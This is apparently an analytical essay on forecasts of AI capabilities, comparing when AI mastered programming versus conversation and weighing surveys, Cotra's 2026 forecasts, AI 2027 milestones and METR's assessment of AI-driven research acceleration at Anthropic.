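In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI might have, including hacking, social manipulation and intelligence amplification (the skills needed to improve AI itself). An AI could have some of these without the others. Bostrom thought intelligence amplification especially important because an AI could use it to acquire the rest, so an AI that was better at programming than at persuasion might soon become as good at persuasion.

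But the same book treats ordinary conversation as one of the last things AI would master. Bostrom reported a common view that understanding language as well as an adult is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. Anyone who built an AI that could do this would probably have already solved the rest of AI, or be very close.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned whether one AI would need many different skills. He expected companies to develop many separate AI services, each for a limited kind of task, and to increasingly automate the work of developing new ones. A coding service could then be far ahead of a customer-service system because they were different products. It would not matter much that the coding service couldn't talk to customers, since a company could use another service for that.

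Developers got both skills, programming and talking to users, from the same model. Language models learned to program from text, so nobody had to build a special mechanism for understanding code.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys give more exact forecasts. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 when AI would be able to do various tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. Its forecast for each task was the date when the average probability reached 50%.

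The team repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an early 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

The table covers the tasks closest to programming and customer service. The 2023 rankings come from a chart in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) and place each item among all 45 forecasts in that survey, from earliest to latest. The February 2023 judgments are from Levermore (2023), who checked the 2016 forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

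| Task | Expected in 2016 | Place in 2023 survey | Has AI met the description? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 1st | By February 2023 | First demonstration |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2023 | 4th | By February 2023 | First demonstration |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | 8th | By February 2023 | First demonstration |
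| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | 15th | Not shown | Competent worker |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game to a layperson | 2026 | 28th | By February 2023 | First demonstration |
| Do the job of a retail salesperson | 2031 | 34th | No | Able to replace a worker |

In 2016 the researchers expected AI to handle telephone banking and to write simple Python programs, such as a good sorting routine, at the same time, 8.2 years later. That figure combines two versions of the question. In the version that asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answers were six years for telephone banking and ten for Python. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected Python first and telephone banking much later.

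Levermore counted a task as done if any publicly known system had managed it, the lowest of the three thresholds. By that standard, AI could answer open-ended questions more than three years earlier than forecast. One example in the survey was a question an electricity company's customer might ask: what does it mean if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave? AI could also explain its moves more than three years early, but the survey required only that the explanation feel concise and complete to a layperson, so a machine could pass with a plausible story unrelated to how it chose the move.

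Levermore judged that AI had not yet matched human operators at telephone banking, and it is still hard to show that it has. The survey's description of the task includes many one-off requests and requires that the AI not annoy customers more than people do. Voice agents now resolve most of Starlink's support calls. But the best score on Sierra's simulated bank, where customers write instead of calling, is about 51%, and nobody seems to have compared AI and human operators on the same calls.

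Some of this lag comes from how the survey described the tasks, since writing a sorting routine is a small exercise and telephone banking is most of somebody's job. A fairer comparison for telephone banking is a task added in 2023, building a website that can take payments, from scratch and without further human input. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported at least a 50% chance of this by 2028. The task came 14th in the forecast order, one place ahead of telephone banking, so the researchers surveyed expected the two at nearly the same time. AI agents that can rebuild a 16,000-line program should be able to build such a site, so programming seems to have come first here too.

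### How good the forecasts were

Levermore also measured the overall accuracy of the 2016 forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

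The researchers' forecasts scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly swapped the forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. However, he ran the swap only once, and his judgments of which tasks AI had done were partly subjective. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to do about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and he judged that it had done ten.

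Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in coding and writing, and more slowly in robotics and playing games. Progress in mathematics was later a much bigger surprise. In 2016 the researchers thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Ten years later, several AI systems got full marks in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students.

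The ease of checking answers helps explain the surprises in coding and mathematics, but not the one in answering open-ended questions. Nobody had an automatic test for a good explanation of why lights dim. Models learned to give one mainly from text, so a large supply of examples can help a skill arrive earlier even without an exact check.

Later surveys differed on whether the expected dates had moved earlier or later. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a separate survey from 2019, found that researchers expected many of the milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. But when Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks across their own surveys, the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later since 2016. The researchers surveyed may have become stricter about what counts as doing a task as they saw AI do rough versions of it.

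### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The surveys also asked some researchers, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every job. The two groups' estimates were decades apart in all three surveys, even though an AI that could do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly, because jobs are made up of tasks.

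| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every job | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why people answered the questions about tasks and jobs differently. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would hold science back. Before the question about jobs, people answered others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

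Respondents may also have estimated when companies would actually replace their staff, although the survey told them to consider only what was feasible. This is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the estimate for jobs as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

An AI that does every task better than people would also do the hardest part of an accountant's job better, so that part can't explain the difference between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. But "task" may suggest something with clear instructions, such as preparing a sales report, while "accountant" also brings to mind noticing that the finance director's forecast looks wrong. If so, the researchers who answered about tasks left out some of the work that the others had in mind.

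Researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs before it could do anything else on the list. But when they named a job that would be among the last to disappear, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Retail salesperson was the only job in the table of tasks above, so its date may be late partly because researchers gave later dates for jobs than for tasks. The 69-year difference between two ways of asking nearly the same question is far longer than any lag between skills that METR has measured.

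### Conversation reached the public first

Language models seemed to reverse the order that Yudkowsky had imagined. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone could have a fluent conversation with it. AI that could handle a programming project came much later. It was early 2026 before Greenblatt could leave agents to do what he judged to be months of work on a large program.

Measured that way, conversation was more than three years ahead. But a fluent reply is a much smaller task than a software project. It is closer to a short working function, which models could already write when ChatGPT came out. The conversational equivalent of a project would be taking over a customer's problem, finding out what she has left out, applying the company's rules and resolving it. The scores from Sierra's bank suggest that programming is now ahead at that level.

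Conversation and programming each have an easy part that arrived around 2022 and a hard part that took years longer. Which skill seems to have come first depends on whether you compare the easy part of conversation with the hard part of programming, or the reverse.

The arrival of ChatGPT refutes the idea that an AI must learn to program before it can learn to talk. It is also evidence against the view that conversation is AI-complete, since fluent conversation arrived years before much else that people can do. A defender of that view could fairly reply that ChatGPT did not understand language as well as an adult, and the models of late 2026 still sometimes misunderstand what a user wants. But this reply narrows the claim to the hardest parts of conversation, and the narrower claim gives little indication of when the easier parts will arrive.

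Developers could still build something like the AI in the hypothetical by training a system only on formal specifications and rewarding it whenever a proof checker accepted its work. That system would never learn English. They have had little reason to do this, because training on human text gives a model useful knowledge about programs as well as about people.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

More recent forecasts test whether people who follow AI closely can now predict the order in which it gains abilities. In January 2026, Cotra published ten forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. For each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts herself in August, with a good deal of help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

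| Field | Easier task (80%) | August 2026 | Harder task (20%) | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an original game as good as an admired one | Not done |
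| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

Cotra concluded that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a little ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in video and organising. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

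Cotra's software forecast proved too low even sooner. In January she expected the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks to be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra then raised her estimate for December to more than 100 hours. METR's November results of about a working week were well above her first forecast but below her second, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

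The largest surprises were therefore in mathematics and software, where computers can check much of the work. Planning a wedding is at the other extreme. No test can show whether the guests will get along, and a caterer may not return the deposit if the AI books the wrong day. Cotra expects unreliability and poor judgment to cause serious trouble in a project of that size. Many people would pay for such a service, and she was sure she would have heard about the first wedding planned entirely by AI and "plausibly would have attended" it.

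Checkability does not explain all the results. It is easy to check who has won a game of Slay the Spire 2, yet AI was still far from matching a top player. The forecast was about learning an unfamiliar game in limited time, so the AI could not rely on thousands of practice games or on published guides. Nobody can automatically grade a story game, but AI was ahead of schedule at making one. Cotra had set a low standard for that task, comparing it with the worst games that people still buy.

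The child's party is harder to explain. A computer could check the budget, the number of replies and whether there was food for a guest with an allergy. Cotra felt that AI already had every skill the party needed, but she had not seen it combine them. Her two AI assistants disagreed about whether AI had already done so without anyone reporting it. She thought agents might manage it if someone spent more time and money on setup than a party was worth. In that case the delay would come from cost and convenience as well as missing skill.

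Ten tasks are too few to settle the question, and Cotra chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which she says favours AI. Her forecasts already allowed for AI being better at some fields than others. AI exceeded them by the most in mathematics, which shows that she underestimated how much better it would be at mathematics than at other fields, but doesn't show that everyone did.

The harder mathematics task came closest to the hypothetical. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof checkers had verified them. Cotra at first thought this settled her forecast about the paper. But several people told her that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write a paper on their own, and she agreed that their writing was still poor. The agents had done the part that a computer could check, but they had yet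 to make it understandable to other mathematicians.

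## Forecasts that start from automated coding

AI agents that can prove a theorem but can't write it up clearly might not stay that way for long. A company could use the agents' programming skill to speed up its AI research, then use that research to improve their writing. Some of the most widely discussed forecasts of AI progress rest on this idea. In them, AI automates coding first, AI research next, and almost all other mental work soon after. An AI that can program but can't explain an electricity bill could exist in these forecasts, but it would be out of date within a few years at most.

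The best known forecast that starts from automated coding is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe it as going from fully automated coding to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, during 2027.

### Coder, researcher, expert at everything

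*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the scenario's first milestone, the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include programming an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth running.

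Later forecasts from the AI Futures Project use a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though the company might still prefer to keep both.

The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, has a similar test. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

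Only this last milestone clearly includes explaining bills, and it requires much more than the clerk's job does. The forecasts therefore give a date by which AI should be able to explain bills, but they are compatible with AI learning to do so years earlier, even before it automates coding. They predict that AI will lack some skills when coding is automated, but don't specify whether customer service will be one of them.

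### Coding without tests

Lifland and Jurkovic made one of their forecasts by listing what AI would still lack once it had mastered RE-Bench, a set of computer-scored AI research tasks that people had worked on for up to eight hours. They then estimated how long each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives their median estimates in months.

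| What AI would still have to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
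| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The gap in the third row is the closest to what an AI would face in handling a customer's request. FutureSearch expected it to take six times as long to close as Jurkovic did, and Lifland's 80% range ran from less than a month to almost four years. The estimates were based partly on how much AI's RE-Bench scores fell when it had only one attempt instead of keeping the best of several. But an AI with only one attempt still has clear instructions and a goal that a computer can score, so this comparison probably understates how hard it is to work without them.

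Lifland and Jurkovic also forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon it would need was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's was six weeks. The AI Futures Project later concluded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### How the forecasters get from coding to research

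In August 2026 the group switched to a method based mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d is the doubling time, then:

time remaining = log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)] × d

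Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for each doubling of the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. Starting from 4, with a doubling time of three and a half months, the calculation gives early 2027.

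The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

After coding, the forecasters consider "research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running. They estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. As AI's taste improves, a company gets more progress from each experiment, which helps it build the next AI. In August they added a delay to this process in their forecast, because a company has to train a new AI system before it benefits from most discoveries. The delay made very fast progress less likely.

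Evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though on questions with checkable answers. Wiblin describes a test at Anthropic based on research decisions its staff had made, in which AI judged whether Claude Mythos proposed a better direction. Mythos did so 64% of the time when staff thought they had chosen badly, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. The test suggests that Mythos could catch some mistakes, but not that it could direct a research programme.

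### Dates that moved both ways

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's medians for the automated coder, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
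|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably by the end of 2027 | Probably by the end of 2027 |

The November forecast is for a harder milestone but has an earlier date. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, the group's members gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

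Forecasters had previously pushed back their dates for automated coding. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, and the forecasting model of December 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later than the scenario had. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. METR then reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. On that measure, Lifland and colleagues put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

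### Closing a three-year gap in one year

Suppose that when AI automates coding, it is still three years of ordinary progress away from doing an accountant's job. If automated coding makes AI research run three times as fast, the gap closes in one year. At that speed, the two-year lag METR estimated for computer use would shrink to eight months. Research could also keep getting faster. If it ran at twice the old speed for six months and four times the old speed for the next six, AI would again make three years' progress in one.

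This argument works even if AI's skills are very uneven when it automates coding, as long as coding helps it acquire the other skills. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2014 about the skills needed to improve AI.

But coding is only part of AI research. If it takes up 40% of the work and becomes 30 times as fast, while the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (0.60 + 0.40 / 30) ≈ 1.6

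The three-year gap would then take 22 months to close. Making the coding instantaneous would hardly shorten this, because the other 60% of the work would still limit the overall speed-up to 1.67 times. As Wiblin notes, engineers at AI companies also spend less of their time coding as AI takes over more of it, so each further improvement in coding saves them less time.

This makes one of Anthropic's figures hard to interpret. The company said in mid-2026 that each staff member was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a fixed limit. If half of the work had been something other than coding, that limit would be twice the old output. An eightfold increase would then mean that either AI was also speeding up the other half or much of the extra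 code was worth little. For example, AI may use more lines to do the same thing, or staff may now ask for small programs that weren't worth writing before. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Greenblatt's trials also suggest that the other 60% will be harder to automate. He thinks that AI can do months of programming when it can easily check its own work and needs no new ideas, but that little AI research meets those conditions. An experiment may need expensive computers for weeks, and if it fails, the researcher may not be able to tell whether the idea was bad or the test was badly done.

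Even a company that automated all its researchers would need computers to run experiments. Wiblin thinks the overall pace of progress might only double, or might rise 10- or 20-fold, and that nobody knows which. One AI researcher told him that some of his own doctoral work, which took a year a decade ago, would now take an afternoon. Yet AI has progressed at a roughly constant rate since then, perhaps because the remaining problems got harder as the tools got better.

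Faster research also can't shorten some waits for feedback, such as the months until a customer's next bill shows whether she understood the last explanation.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, an outside group that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about the company's models, computing and staff, and on about 15 interviews. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

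METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

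This was more than most forecasters had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's findings a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. The group's forecasting model had put the chance of that at less than 4%.

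In July, Wiblin had offered a less dramatic explanation for a sudden jump in Anthropic's scores. Claude Mythos was unusually large, so it might have produced a one-time gain of several months' progress, after which the old pace seemed to resume. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable reading of the public models alone. But the faster pace appears to have continued when the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

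The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons for the 80% guess.

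### Whether coding alone could explain it

Doubling AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. AI improves because companies train it on more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for 2 to 3, since AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
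2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Discovering methods 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of 10.

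Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Cotra compares it to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside.

If coding was 40% of the work, automating it alone can't make the whole ten times as fast, because even instant coding would give a speedup of only 1.67 times. With coding 30 times as fast, the other 60% would have to run about seven times as fast to reach a tenfold speedup overall. AI would need to be helping a great deal with tasks such as interpreting results and planning experiments, which would be good evidence that its research skills don't lag far behind its coding.

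METR's lower estimates lead to a weaker conclusion. This calculation assumes that better methods used to account for half of AI progress, that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and that ideas haven't become harder to find. An overall speed-up of 1.4 then implies that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by about 2.7, still more than faster coding could explain. A speed-up of 1.1 implies a factor of only 1.3, which faster coding could produce by itself. How much coding could explain also depends on its share of the job, taken here as 40%. A job that was 80% coding could run up to five times as fast.

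Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he became considerably more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. He thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the most extreme claims about how much experiments limit progress. Experiments could still become a bottleneck later, when AI supplies far more labour but the company has a limited number of chips.

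The main weakness of METR's evidence for the feedback argument is what the index measures. METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI research could be making AI twice as good at passing benchmarks each year while its conversation or judgment improves at the old rate. A three-year gap in judging which costs are investments would then still take three years to close.

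### Research may need the same skills as everything else

Erdil's forecasting rule put software engineering among the first work AI would automate. He and Matthew Barnett, formerly of Epoch AI, have also argued that automating AI research would take the same broad skills as automating everything else. A researcher has to notice when a result looks wrong, stick with a plan for months, and persuade colleagues that an experiment deserves scarce computing power. An AI that could do all this could probably also do office work such as questioning a finance director's forecast or finding out what an invoice was for.

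On this view, AI wouldn't spend a long period running its own research while being unable to do ordinary office work. Automating AI research would also be less of a shortcut to the missing skills, because the research would require many of them first. Erdil and Barnett expect several skills to arrive fairly close together because they think programming is too small a part of research to automate it alone. People who find the hypothetical absurd expect the same timing, but because they assume that an AI good at programming must be good at easier work.

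Mechanize, a company Erdil and Barnett helped found, similarly argues that AI could write nearly all of a company's code without replacing its engineers, who also decide what to build and answer for the result. Anthropic's experience so far fits this. Wiblin reported in July that Claude wrote 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, but the company still employed engineers.

The best reply to Erdil and Barnett is that AI might not need every skill that human researchers have. Wiblin suggests that AI researchers could perhaps succeed despite being mediocre at some parts of the job if there were very many of them and they thought very fast. An AI that is poor at choosing experiments could try a thousand cheap ones and keep the best. This would work less well for experiments that each take weeks on expensive computers.

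Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute a later step in the feedback argument. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its abilities do. If the chasm is growing, faster research is mostly improving the skills that are already strongest. The electricity company might still need its accountant for many years, even if its software improved every month.

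### Whether the gap is growing

Wiblin agrees that AI is much worse at "messy" work, such as running a café, than at "clean" work with clear instructions and quick feedback. He thinks it probably also improves more slowly at messy work, but considers the question unsettled because the two kinds of work have no common measure.

Whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is growing depends on how it is measured. Suppose that over a year, AI's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on clean tasks and from 2% to 8% on messy ones. The gap almost doubles in percentage points, from 38 to 72. But AI used to succeed 20 times as often on clean tasks and now succeeds 10 times as often, so the gap halves when measured as a ratio. Neither measure shows when AI will be good enough at messy work to replace anyone.

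Wiblin also notes that companies train AI heavily on tasks that can be checked automatically, and that some of what it learns may carry over to tasks that can't. If a lot carries over, more of the same training could eventually give AI the accountant's judgment too. If little does, AI could become a superhuman programmer while remaining mediocre at running a small business. He says outsiders have almost no idea how much carries over, although AI companies may know from their own experiments.

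A company could test whether coding practice improves other skills by training two copies of a model, giving one much more practice at checkable coding tasks, and having people grade both on answers to customers and plans for a shop. The final scores of ordinary models can't settle the question, because developers work on many skills at once.

### What would prove each side wrong

The AI Futures Project's November forecast will be the easiest to check. It will look wrong if, at the end of 2027, AI companies would still clearly rather have the best human researchers than AI alone, unless governments or companies have deliberately slowed AI down. If AI came to do almost all coding and companies' overall progress hardly sped up, that would be stronger evidence against the feedback argument. METR's findings already count against the strictest form of the objection to that argument, though its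 lowest estimates don't entirely rule it out.

Erdil and Barnett's view would be hard to defend if a company let AI run its research for a year with almost no human researchers, while the same AI still couldn't do an accountant's ordinary work competently. AI making human researchers ten times as fast would not be enough, because those researchers could still be supplying the skills that AI lacks. An electricity company keeping its accountant would not be enough either, because she may be there for legal reasons or because nobody has reorganised her job.

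The claim of a growing chasm would be wrong if AI started meeting employers' standards on open-ended work about as soon as it did on comparable checkable work. The evidence so far is mixed. AI's designs for new tests have almost satisfied METR's researchers, but no model has met Epoch's standard for an employee. Wiblin says he would change his mind considerably if AI-run businesses like those of Andon Labs made a profit and competed successfully with human managers.

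*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. It also asked which test results would change their minds about AI speeding up its own development. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, however, the experts' median forecast rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely.
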